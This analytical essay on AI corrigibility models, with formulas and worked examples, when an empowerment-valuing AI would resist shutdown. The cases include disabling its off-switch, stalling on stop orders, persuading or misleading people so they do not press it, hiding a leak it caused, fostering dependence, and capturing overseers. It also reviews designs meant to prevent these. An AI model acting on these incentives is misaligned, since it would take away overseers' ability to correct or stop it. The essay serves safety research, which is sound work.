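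This kind of assistant gives control back after each completion, which is a little like pausing itself, but it stops because the text has become hard to predict, not because the person told it to. The method scores continuations of a text, so the score doesn't include the person's power to interrupt the assistant or switch it off. Including that power would require modeling what the person could do with the assistant on and with it off, as Heitzig and Potham's approach does.

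*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about how an agent behaves, the agent's own empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward across many goals. A high value therefore indicates a generally capable agent. An estimate of this empowerment could supply the number e in the self-term, but not the switch value b or the dependence gap d, which measure people's power.

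## People who depend on the AI, and people who do not hold the switch

The dependence gap, d, is the difference between a person's power with the AI running (y) and with it off (x). As d grows, every condition for keeping the off-switch becomes harder to meet. An AI may measure a gap of 3 bits because it does something vital for the person, because the person has lost a skill since the AI took over that task, or because the measurement is wrong. An AI that values human power responds the same way in all three cases, although they are not equally good reasons to delay a shutdown.

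The conditions so far also assume that one person both uses the AI and holds its switch. But an operator may hold the switch to a service that thousands of people rely on, and a robot may get in the way of someone it doesn't serve.

### Help that people cannot do without

A person with diabetes may rely on an automated pump for insulin. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the phone app for one of its pumps because the app could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the pump's battery and making the pump shut down early. The FDA, the US medical regulator, warned that a shutdown suspends insulin delivery and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be life-threatening. It listed 224 reported injuries as of April 15, 2024.

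This dependence is real, so an AI running such a pump would be right to estimate a large gap, and right not to stop at once if someone pressed the button while the user was asleep. But the danger lasts only until the user has another source of insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care told users to always carry back-up supplies. In the model, these serve the same purpose as a replacement robot, because the person loses d bits for a few steps instead of forever. Real dependence therefore justifies delaying a shutdown for as long as a safe handover takes, but not disabling the switch.

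Designers can also shorten the handover. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically using their own sensor readings. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the guidance defines "fallback mode" as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. Organisations can prepare similarly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed transitions all raise x, and so reduce d without making the AI less useful.

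### Help that wears away a skill

An AI can also create dependence by reducing what people can do alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In one experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the control group.

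Part of that difference may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, so they repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start. The gap shrank, to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, but remained statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last comparison doesn't establish cause.

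Suppose every goal on a person's list requires solving one such problem. The fall from 77 to 71 per cent then lowers the person's unaided power by 2 × log₂(0.77/0.71), or about 0.23 bits, in Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2. That fall came after a session of roughly 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would accumulate or fade with longer use.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a before-and-after study of doctors who began using AI routinely to detect adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel. Their detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Sánchez treats the fall as a reason to investigate, because other changes over the same period could explain it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed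 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use, and found no significant loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

How people use an AI's help may matter more than how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with 124 people. Participants who spent more of their time reasoning alone gained more skill. The number of requests for help was not associated with skill gains once the researchers accounted for this independent reasoning and for initial ability.

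Once a person has lost a skill, shutting down the AI causes them a loss as real as the pump user's. The shutdown may have to wait while they relearn the task or find someone else to do it. But if the AI keeps doing the whole task during the delay, they will be no better prepared when it ends.

### A gap that exists only in the measurement

A measured gap can also result from how the designer lists the goals. Suppose a person can attain eight goals alone, and a household robot adds 56 more by offering 56 colours of mood lighting. The person has 6 bits of power with the robot and 3 without it, so d is 3 bits. If the designer had listed the lighting as a single goal, the robot's help would be the same, but d would be log₂ 9 − 3, or about 0.17 bits. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99 and no self-term, the loss from leaving a permanent off-switch in reach would fall from 2.97 bits to about 0.17.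 The robot would then keep a switch worth one bit.

The robot's model may also underrate what people can do without it. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, many programmers lost access to it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no overall change in the productivity of experienced developers during the ban, and less experienced developers produced more and better work. A model that assumed these people would do much worse without ChatGPT would have been wrong, at least over a few weeks and with the tools of that time.

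Asking people how much they need an AI may not correct the estimate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent. Today's tools are far stronger, but the experiment still shows how badly people can judge the help they get. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots knew they were capable but still felt lost without the chatbots.

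The opposite error is also possible. Wu and colleagues found that participants' performance with AI help led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. An AI that judged people's unaided ability from their performance with help would set x too high and might not notice that it had made them dependent.

If the estimated gap in a person's empowerment is a measurement artefact, it does not justify any delay in switching off the AI, because the person loses little when the AI stops. But the AI cannot tell from its own estimate whether the gap is real, so it would resist being switched off as firmly for a mistaken gap of 3 bits as for a real one.

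### Why a human term can reward dependence

An AI that values human power gets credit for raising y whenever it is running. It bears the cost of lowering x only during the time it expects to be off. Suppose a new way of helping adds u bits to what the person can do with the AI and takes w bits from what they can do alone. If the person keeps the AI paused for a share p of the time and the AI simply adds up bits, the new way scores higher when

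(1 − p) × u > p × w.

When p is 0.1, a gain of one bit makes up for a loss of almost nine bits. If the pause button doesn't work, p is 0 and any gain makes up for any loss.

Heitzig and Potham's objective protects unaided ability better than this, because it penalises power that is uneven over time. But the penalty also gives the AI more reason to disable the button. Consider a robot with one user, a gap of 3 bits and a pause button worth one bit, which the user would keep pressed for a tenth of the time. The robot could keep helping as it does now, or it could take over the cooking completely, which would increase y by one bit but soon reduce the user's x by one bit. The table compares a robot that adds up bits with one that minimises Heitzig and Potham's loss at k = 1, where each extra bit of power halves the loss.

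| Robot's choice | Average power, in bits above y | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Help as now, button works | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Help as now, button disabled | 0 | 1 |
| Take over cooking, button works | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Take over cooking, button disabled | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot that adds up bits takes over the cooking and keeps the button. Taking over the cooking increases the other robot's loss if the button still works, because the user would have so little power during pauses. Disabling the button also increases its loss if the help stays the same. But doing both gives the lowest loss. A designer who tested the two changes separately would wrongly conclude that this robot protects both the user's skills and the button.

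Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills. It has some incentive to do so, because many skills are useful with or without an AI, and teaching them raises both y and x. It has no such incentive to teach skills that matter only when it is off, such as cooking when the robot cooks every meal. Heitzig and Potham accept that reducing dependence would need a further change to the design.

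### Assuming that the AI will fail

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may stop working at any step, with probability δ, whatever anyone does with the switch. They would add this assumption in a layer around the AI's learned model of the world, so that the AI could keep learning about everything else without concluding from experience that it hardly ever fails.

In the simple model of permanent shutdown, suppose that a failure is permanent too and leaves the person with x bits. The AI then receives the benefit of running at the next step only if it has not failed, so γ becomes γ(1 − δ) in the condition for leaving the switch working:

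**b > [γ(1 − δ)q / (1 − γ(1 − δ))] × (d + r·e).**

With the earlier numbers (q = 0.01, d = 3 and a self-term worth one bit), the right side is:

| Assumed failure rate δ | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 39.96 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 3.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

At δ = 0.05, the AI leaves a switch worth one bit in place in both columns. It would do so at any γ below 1, because the right side never rises above 0.76. An AI that expects to fail soon gains little by preventing a shutdown, however far ahead it looks.

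This differs from giving the AI a short horizon, because the AI still counts the person's power after it fails. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, teaching someone a skill that permanently adds one bit is worth 100 bits in total, whereas providing the same bit only while the AI runs is worth about 17.

The assumption also changes the incentive to create dependence. If the switch is disabled and lost skills never return, the new way of helping now scores higher only when

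u > [γδ / (1 − γ)] × w.

Heitzig and Potham require δ to be greater than 1 − γ. At that minimum, a bit of lost skill counts almost exactly as much as a bit of gained help, and at δ = 0.05 it counts nearly five times as much. The minimum is too low to keep the switch in the example, because it leaves the right side at 1.97. Keeping the switch requires a δ of about 0.03.

It can also help if an AI expects to fail temporarily. The robot in the cooking example would neither take over the cooking nor disable its button if it assumed that it would be out of action more than about 4 per cent of the time.

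The remedy has limits. If dependence has reduced the switch's value to 0.17 bits, δ has to be about 0.18 at γ = 0.99, so the AI must assume a failure every five or six steps. An AI that assumed this would neglect useful work that needs its continued presence. The assumption also doesn't help much once the robot sees the person reaching for the button. With q at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the right side is about 32 bits.

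Heitzig and Potham also suggest a stronger assumption, that the AI may become corrupted and start working against human power, which gives the switch value as protection. Suppose the person has 10 bits of power with the AI's help and 7 without it, and that a corrupted AI would leave them with none unless they could switch it off immediately. Without a self-term, the AI in the example keeps the switch if it puts the chance of corruption above about 0.13 per cent per step. The threshold for ordinary failure is 1.9 per cent. This result requires the switch to still work after the AI has turned against its user.

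### One switch and many users

An AI service may have far more users than people who can turn it off. Suppose m people hold the switch and each gains b bits from it, while N users would each lose d bits in a permanent shutdown. If the AI adds up everyone's bits equally, it leaves the switch working when

**m × b > [γq / (1 − γ)] × (N × d + r·e).**

With one holder, 1,000 users, a gap of 3 bits each and γ = 0.9, the right side is about 270 bits, compared with one bit for the switch. The self-term is 1/3,001 of that, so setting r to 0 changes almost nothing. For a pause button, the factor in square brackets is γp, so this service would tolerate about three hours of pauses a year.

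Some of this caution is reasonable, since an operator should not casually stop a system that keeps 1,000 patients alive. But the sum does not distinguish between a large loss for a few people and a trivial loss for many. If a million users would each lose a thousandth of a bit, the total loss is 1,000 bits, so an artefact too small to matter for one person can decide the outcome for a popular service.

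Giving the switch to more people helps less than the formula suggests. If each of the m holders would press it independently with a small probability q₀, then q is about m × q₀, and m cancels from both sides. Requiring several holders to agree would keep q down, but it would also lower b, because each holder would have less control over whether the AI runs.

The sum should also include people whom the AI hinders. Their gaps are negative, so including them in the human term reduces the total loss from shutdown.

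### When one person's last option counts most

If everyone's bits are added up equally, gains to a large group can outweigh one person's loss of everything. The inequality aversion in Heitzig and Potham's objective, ξ, limits this. Under their Corollary 4.1, gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit.

The proof uses a total that the AI tries to keep low, to which each person with I bits of power adds 2^(−ξI). Before the change, at most 2^ξ people are involved and each has one bit, so the total is at most 2^ξ × 2^(−ξ) = 1. Afterwards, the person with no power left adds 1, and the others still add something, however much they have gained, so the total is more than 1.

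The protection is weaker for people who have more options. At ξ = 1, the AI may take one option from someone with many if it gives two to another person with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many.

For an off-switch, the result depends on how much power the holders already have. Suppose one person has one bit with the AI running and none when it is paused. There are m switch-holders who don't depend on the AI. Each has h bits without the switch and one more with it. With η, the aversion to uneven power over time, set to 1, the AI keeps the pause button only if

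γp < m × 2^(−ξh).

The table gives the highest share of time for which the AI would accept being paused when there is one holder.

| Holder's power without the switch (bits) | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 0.0000001% |

If the AI added up bits equally, one holder would be enough to protect the button at any p. With ξ at 1, it takes more than 100 holders with 10 bits each to protect a button that they use a tenth of the time. A measure that favors the powerless gives little weight to the control that officials and company engineers have over the AI, because they probably have many other options.

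Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which fits the pump user well but fits less well when the AI has created the dependence. An AI that gradually took away one person's last unaided ability could give itself a reason to overrule many switch-holders. An AI that wrongly believed someone was helpless would have the same reason.

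Inequality aversion can also protect the switch. If the holder has no other power (h = 0), the AI in this example leaves the switch in place no matter how often they use it.

### When the AI serves somebody else

All these sums assume that the human term includes the person who holds the switch, but a personal assistant may value only its user's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how such an assistant affects a bystander. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander pursued their own goals, while the researchers trained the assistant to help the user. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

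The main experiment used 400 layouts and four kinds of assistant. When the researchers trained the assistants to maximise the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or blocked a passage. Others left a bystander stuck in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

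In one version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants trained to infer and pursue the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for those that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistants' calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so these assistants had less reason to stop the bystander.

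A separate test used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximise the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached their goals more often, but the user less often.

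The experiments show that helping one person can reduce another person's control without anyone intending it. They don't show that an assistant would disable an off-switch, because none of the grids contained one. If a bystander held the switch, an assistant that valued only its user's power would give that switch no value (b = 0). The condition for leaving the switch working would then fail for any q above 0 if the user gains anything from the assistant, even when r is 0.

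Adding the bystander to the human term gives the switch a value again, but the assistant still has to weigh that value against the user's loss. With the earlier numbers and γ at 0.99, the assistant would still disable a permanent off-switch worth one bit. A company that sells personal assistants could also be tempted to give bystanders less weight because of the user's loss, which would reduce the value of a switch they hold.

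Yang and colleagues measured disempowerment by comparison with an assistant that acted at random and so sometimes freed the bystander from the corner by accident. Some of the losses they found were therefore failures to help. Similarly, a robot might never touch a neighbour's stop button but also not repair it when it breaks. To value the repair, the robot would need a model of what the neighbour could do with a working button, and Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know every bystander's possible actions.

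## Having an off-switch and being able to use it

Repairing a neighbour's stop button raises the neighbour's empowerment even if they never press it. An AI that values human power is in much the same position as Salge and Polani's agent at the edge of a cliff, which values being able to jump but doesn't want to. If that agent might slip, it moves back a little.

Being able to press an off-switch adds b bits to the person's empowerment, while pressing it subtracts d + r·e bits per step for as long as the AI is off. The AI therefore does best with a working switch that nobody presses. If it expects a press, it can disable the switch and lose the b bits, or keep the switch and make a press less likely.

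### Why influencing the person can beat disabling the switch

In the simple model of permanent shutdown, the benefit of leaving the switch working depends on how often the person presses it. For the robot in the earlier example (γ = 0.99, b = 1, d = 3 and a self-term worth one bit), leaving the switch working instead of disabling it changes the total score by this many bits:

| Chance of a press per step (q) | With the self-term | With r = 0 |
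|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −149 | −99 |
| 0.0025 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 55 | 64 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

At q = 0.01, the robot gains 149 bits by disabling the switch. It would gain 249 bits by persuading the person never to press the switch, because the person would also keep the option of pressing it. If persuasion only reduced q to 0.001, the robot would still gain 204 bits. Even without a self-term, the robot gains more from persuasion than from disabling the switch.

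The robot has the same motive even when it has no reason to disable the switch. Suppose the person keeps this robot paused a tenth of the time. The robot leaves the pause button working, but it would gain about 40 bits if the person stopped using the button, or 30 bits if r were 0. The motive disappears only when d + r·e is zero or negative.

Suppose the robot has cracked a water pipe. It could tell the person that the damp patch is an old stain, or mop up the water before they see it. Neither would reduce the person's empowerment, measured as channel capacity, because that depends on what the person could do, not on what they know or want.

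Heitzig and Potham's measure detects some of these tactics, because it includes a model of how people pursue each goal. If the robot convinced the person that the button was broken, someone who wanted the robot off would not press it, so their measured power would fall. Someone who wanted a dry kitchen would also be less likely to get one if they didn't know about the leak. But if the robot talked the person out of wanting it off, their measured power would stay the same, because the measure depends on what they would do if they did want it off.

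Heitzig and Potham expect some manipulation from their robot. If accurate beliefs about how others will behave would make everyone's goals harder to attain, the robot might give people false ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing it for the difference between people's beliefs and its predictions. Their analysis of the pause and destroy buttons treats the probability of each being pressed as fixed, so it doesn't cover a robot that tries to change those probabilities.

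An AI can also make people less likely to press the off-switch by doing its job well. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls it trust when people who see an AI's conduct clearly become less inclined to overrule it, and capture when the AI gets the same result by degrading their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. One test is to suppose that people always see the AI's conduct accurately. If the AI's best plan would then be worth less to it, the plan relied on capture. People watching only the button could not tell trust from capture, because nobody presses it in either case.

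### Before and after the command

Some off-switches cut the power whatever the AI does. Others are commands that work only if the AI carries them out, and an AI may value being obedient before it gets the command but not want to obey when it comes.

Before any command, reliable obedience gives the person b bits per step. Once the person has ordered a permanent shutdown, obeying gives up d + r·e bits in every later step, or (d + r·e) / (1 − γ) in total. For the robot in the example, the total is 400 bits, or 300 without the self-term. The switch value b no longer counts in favor of obeying, because the person will have no switch after a permanent shutdown.

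The earlier condition for leaving a switch working therefore shows when the robot would agree to be bound to obey, but not whether it would obey if it could reconsider when the command came. At q = 0.001, being bound is worth 55 bits to the robot, but if it is free to reconsider, it refuses. A robot that could predict this refusal would set b to 0 from the start, because the person never had the option of stopping it.

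A pause is different because the person can use the switch again afterwards. Suppose the robot expects a single refusal to make the command worthless from then on, and later pauses are rare enough to ignore. Refusing would lose 100 bits of switch value, while obeying a ten-step pause would lose 38 bits, so the robot would obey. It would accept pauses of up to 28 steps. A robot that expected to hide its refusal, or to be forgiven for it, would have less reason to obey.

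### What a binding commitment adds

Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would choose to commit itself to a policy if it could. They assume a single, perfectly rational person who considers any action possible unless the robot has ruled it out. They also assume that the robot always takes the best action by its own measure, and that the person's goals do not depend on whether the robot has made a commitment. Under these assumptions, the robot does at least as well by committing to a policy as by keeping its options open, and usually does better.

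The proof compares a robot that has committed to a policy with one that follows the same policy without announcing it. Both act identically, but a person who knows what the robot will do can plan for it, so their chance of attaining each goal is at least as high with the committed robot. A robot that maximised channel capacity would not have this reason to commit, because channel capacity does not depend on what the person believes.

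The result does not settle whether the robot would commit to obeying a stop command. According to the proposition, the robot commits to the policy that would be best without a commitment, and the proof assumes that an unbound robot would actually follow that policy. This assumption can fail with a stop command, because the best plan at the start may include obeying even though a robot that decides again after the command would refuse. If the robot commits to the original plan, the person gains a working switch, but if it commits to refusing, they learn only that the switch doesn't work. The proposition also assumes that the robot has some way to bind itself.

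A robot usually can't explain a complicated policy in full, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a few buttons. The robot labels each button with a policy that it will follow if the person presses it, and chooses the set of policies that best covers the person's possible goals. With only a few buttons, the robot might not include one for stopping, particularly if most of those goals require it to be running.

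### When confirmation becomes delay

People sometimes give the wrong order, so a robot may have good reason to check. Heitzig and Potham model a person who wants the robot to do either A or B and makes the wrong choice with probability ε each time. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row, k, the person must choose the same action before it acts. If the person fails to confirm, the process starts again. The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is

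C = γ_h^k × (1 − ε)^k / {1 − γ_h^k × [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k]}.

With a discount factor γ_h of 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Matching orders required (k) | Chance of the wrong action | Average steps before acting | Discounted chance of success (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The robot does best by asking once before it obeys. Asking a second time would prevent a few more mistakes, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that benefit. If the person were more patient, with γ_h at 0.999, the robot would ask twice. More frequent mistakes can also justify more questions, but only up to a point, because an unreliable person often fails to confirm a correct order.

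This result assumes a perfectly impatient robot, which considers only the power the person has when they are about to give the order. A patient robot has another reason to ask because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, delaying an irreversible action leaves the person able to decide for longer. They expect the robot to obey eventually, since otherwise the person could not attain the goal behind the order, but this reasoning doesn't limit how long the robot may take.

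Suppose the robot in the shutdown example, with q at 0.001, could add a ten-step delay before shutting down. If it decides before the order comes, the delay isn't worthwhile. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, the delay reduces the switch value from 1 bit to about 0.86, for a total loss of about 13 bits before the expected shutdown. The extra running time is worth only about 3 bits, because the order may be a long way off. Once the order has come, the same ten steps are worth 38 bits, and the earlier loss no longer affects the decision. A robot therefore has a reason to stall if it chooses how many questions to ask after hearing the order.

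In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the number of questions a robot asks depends only on how often the person makes mistakes and how much they mind waiting. If a robot asks more questions as people come to depend on it, or asks them to confirm orders to stop more often than other orders that are equally hard to undo, it is probably stalling. An order to pause needs little checking, because the person can restart the robot if the order was a mistake.

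### Protecting people but not their veto

An AI that serves many people may have only a few overseers to influence. Clark considers an AI that correctly aims at human welfare. Wiping out humanity would defeat its purpose, but making its overseers less likely to intervene might not harm anyone. Protecting people's welfare does not protect their ability to overrule the AI unless its goal also includes their informed control over it.

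The argument applies only to an AI that doesn't expect an intervention to teach it anything about its goal or to catch its mistakes. Such an AI regards every intervention that would set its goal back as a pure loss. The argument doesn't cover an AI that is certain of its goal but expects to make mistakes in pursuing it, because that AI may benefit from being stopped.

If the AI adds up everyone's welfare equally, manipulating a few overseers reduces the total by no more than those overseers' own welfare. The goal deters the AI only if

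N ≤ μ × ρ,

where N is the net gain from influencing the overseers, as a share of the most the AI could achieve. The overseers' share of the population is ρ, and μ is the share of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. Clark estimates that AI companies and their regulators employ roughly 20,000 people, out of 8.1 billion. The goal then deters only influence that gains less than about 0.00025 per cent of what the AI could achieve. In a community of 10,000 people with 200 overseers drawn from its own members, the limit is 2 per cent. If the AI counts only its users' welfare and none of the overseers are users, the limit is zero.

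These figures assume that the most the AI could achieve equals the population's entire welfare, and that the manipulation affects only the overseers. Misleading the general public would damage the goal much more. The argument also fails if the AI gives enough priority to the worst off, treats manipulation as forbidden, or counts unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone living under it. Clark does not estimate N. An AI that people rarely have reason to stop would gain little from influencing them, and if doing so would harm its goal more than help it, the AI would have no reason to try under this argument.

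An objective that adds up human power has much the same weakness. If the AI influences m overseers, the human term falls by at most m × b bits, the amount their control contributed. Persuasion that leaves them able to press the switch may not lower it at all. The public also loses some control over the AI, but one voter's influence over the AI is close to zero bits, so adding up individual power misses most of this loss. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring a group's power to attain shared goals, which might capture the loss, but they don't develop the idea.

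Clark also tested whether eight current AI models could derive the incentive from its premises. Each model read a description of an agent with a fixed goal whose overseers could intervene, but whose interventions would have no corrective value. Of the 79 answers, 60 concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. Six of the eight models derived the full argument in most of their answers. The conclusion is therefore easy to reach from the premises, but the test did not measure what the models would do in the agent's position.

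Giving more people a veto would raise the cost of capture. So would an AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because capturing them would mean losing those corrections. That loss does not shrink as the population grows, although it may shrink as the AI becomes more competent. (The off-switch game relies on a related idea, in which an AI that is unsure of its goal learns from being switched off.)

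### When people want fewer options

The writer Jacob Cannell has proposed an AI that would pursue people's long-term empowerment as most of its objective. Critics replied that people sometimes have good reasons to choose less empowerment. For example, tourists shut themselves in a submarine to see the deep ocean, and protesters have themselves tied to a tree. Their hardest case was a person who decides to die after a very long life. An AI that aimed only to increase people's power would oppose all of these choices.

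One critic cited an experiment with a simulated lunar lander, in which a copilot program gave weight to the pilot's empowerment. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell answered that the game was too short, and that landing would increase the crew's empowerment if the fuel could run out and they had years of work ahead on the surface. He accepted that empowerment favors saving over spending, and suggested using learned human values for short-term choices. He also argued that an AI aligned with human values would prevent suicide.

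A longer time horizon may get the lander to land, but it only increases the measured loss of empowerment when someone wants to switch off a useful AI permanently. One critic argued that people still need corrigibility if they have to overpower or bargain with the AI to get something they may reasonably want.

Another objection was that the AI could give people control they cannot use. For example, it could put a person in front of a machine that scrambles their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would affect everything, but they would not know how to bring about anything they wanted. An off-switch hidden among thousands of unlabelled buttons would have the same problem. Heitzig and Potham's measure would assign the person little power in either case, provided it modelled their confusion correctly.

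### What a usable switch requires

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility that covers both the AI's response to an instruction and its influence on the person giving it. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the AI would shut down if the person asked, even in situations where they would not normally ask. Any other AI systems it has created must shut down too.
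- **Vigilance:** the AI ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know and how the AI actually behaves, they could expect to be worse off if it continued.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

The third condition prevents an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. If shutting it down would do serious harm, a vigilant person might never ask it to shut down, and the AI would then never have to obey.

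Carey and Everitt illustrate the definition with a chatbot that can manipulate its user and follow or reverse the user's instruction. One version obeys without manipulating the user. Another manipulates the user into giving the opposite of the instruction they need, then reverses it. Both shut down when they should in the example. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the second version would leave them worse off than if it had shut down. The first would still work as intended, because its behavior depends on what the user asks for.

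They prove that a shutdown-instructable AI leaves the person at or above the neutral baseline on average. They also show that obedience and vigilance both hold exactly when the AI would do at least as well for the person as shutting down, even if the person's values changed, as long as the change did not make them less vigilant.

A human-empowerment term supports some of these conditions better than others. Before any command, it gives the AI a reason to be obedient, because a reliable command adds b bits. But the AI's preference for fewer presses gives it a reason to undermine vigilance, and the credit it gets for being useful can reward it for making people dependent on it, which caution rules out. Carey and Everitt instead propose choosing the AI's policy only from those that meet all three conditions, so that it cannot trade people's control of the switch for more helpfulness.

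The proposal is hard to put into practice because vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the person. If designers knew what that was, they could have the AI pursue it directly. Vigilance may also require constant supervision. The definition still permits manipulation if the AI offsets it with enough benefit. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

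Designers can still test whether an AI meets the definition without looking inside it. The kitchen robot is obedient if it stops whenever the person presses the button, even if it mops up every leak before they can see it. Whether it also ensures vigilance depends on whether the person would have pressed the button if they had seen the water.

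## Other ways to protect the switch

Setting r to 0, or having the AI assume that it may fail, makes the AI more likely to keep a permanent off-switch, but it still weighs the switch's b bits against the losses from a shutdown. Several researchers have proposed objectives that change this comparison.

### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five objectives, weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for violating any of the other four. In a single round, the AI can act at once and bypass the switch, propose an action and wait for a yes or no, or switch itself off. The table lists the objectives in order, with weights and task limits chosen here for illustration.

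| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 1,000 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance of a working switch stays the same, down to −1 | 600 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the AI says is true, otherwise −1 | 500 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other measures stays the same, down to −1 | 400 |
| The task | From −10 to 10 | 1 |

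The human term and the self-term could take the place of the task. If the AI acts without approval, it loses 2,000 points on deference. The most it could gain elsewhere is 1,000 on truthfulness, 400 on low impact and 20 on the task, so it waits. Waiting leaves the switch alone, so the second objective never favors acting. In general, Nayebi requires the weights to fall from first to last and to satisfy

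w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + B·w₅, w₃ > ½w₄ + B·w₅ and w₄ > (2B/c)·w₅,

where B is the largest possible task score and c is the smallest penalty for a side effect. The first theorem states that every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. It holds whatever the AI and the person can each see, and even if the person sometimes decides badly.

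Salge and Polani objected that under a strict ranking, the first term would determine nearly every decision. Nayebi's higher objectives mostly avoid this problem because they have maximum values. Once an AI has waited for approval, it cannot defer any further, so the lower objectives determine what it proposes. The low-impact objective does not avoid the problem, because almost any useful action changes something. Tiny side effects also make c small, so w₄ and all the weights above it must be larger. Nayebi suggests rounding the penalties up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a set margin.

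A second theorem covers an AI that has learned its objectives imperfectly. The chance of a violation is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned score. With the weights in the table and c at 0.1, the constant is about 0.053. Even with perfect planning, the learned score would have to be accurate to within 0.05 points to guarantee a chance below 1 per cent, on a scale where deference alone is worth 1,000.

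The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to AIs that build other AIs, provided the new AIs inherit the same objectives. It requires the safety margins to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M is the largest score possible in one round. But the smallest margin is always less than w₄, and the conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times w₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, an average look-ahead of less than a ninth of a step, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an AI that plans.

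Rewarding an AI for deference can give it an incentive to disable the switch. Suppose an AI earns deference points at every step while it runs and none once it is off. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an AI that expected a permanent shutdown could disable the switch, lose about 4,000 points at most, and then collect up to 99,000 points for deferring in later steps. Ranking the totals strictly instead of weighting them would not help, because the AI would still get more deference points by staying on. Designers could remove this incentive by giving the AI the maximum deference points for each step while it is off.

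The objective for switch access also penalises any increase or decrease in access relative to doing nothing. An AI that repaired a broken switch would therefore lose points, although Soares and colleagues want it to make the repair. A human term would reward the repair with b bits per step, but the ranking would override that reward. The truthfulness objective would stop the kitchen robot from calling a leak an old stain, but not from mopping up the water before anyone sees it.

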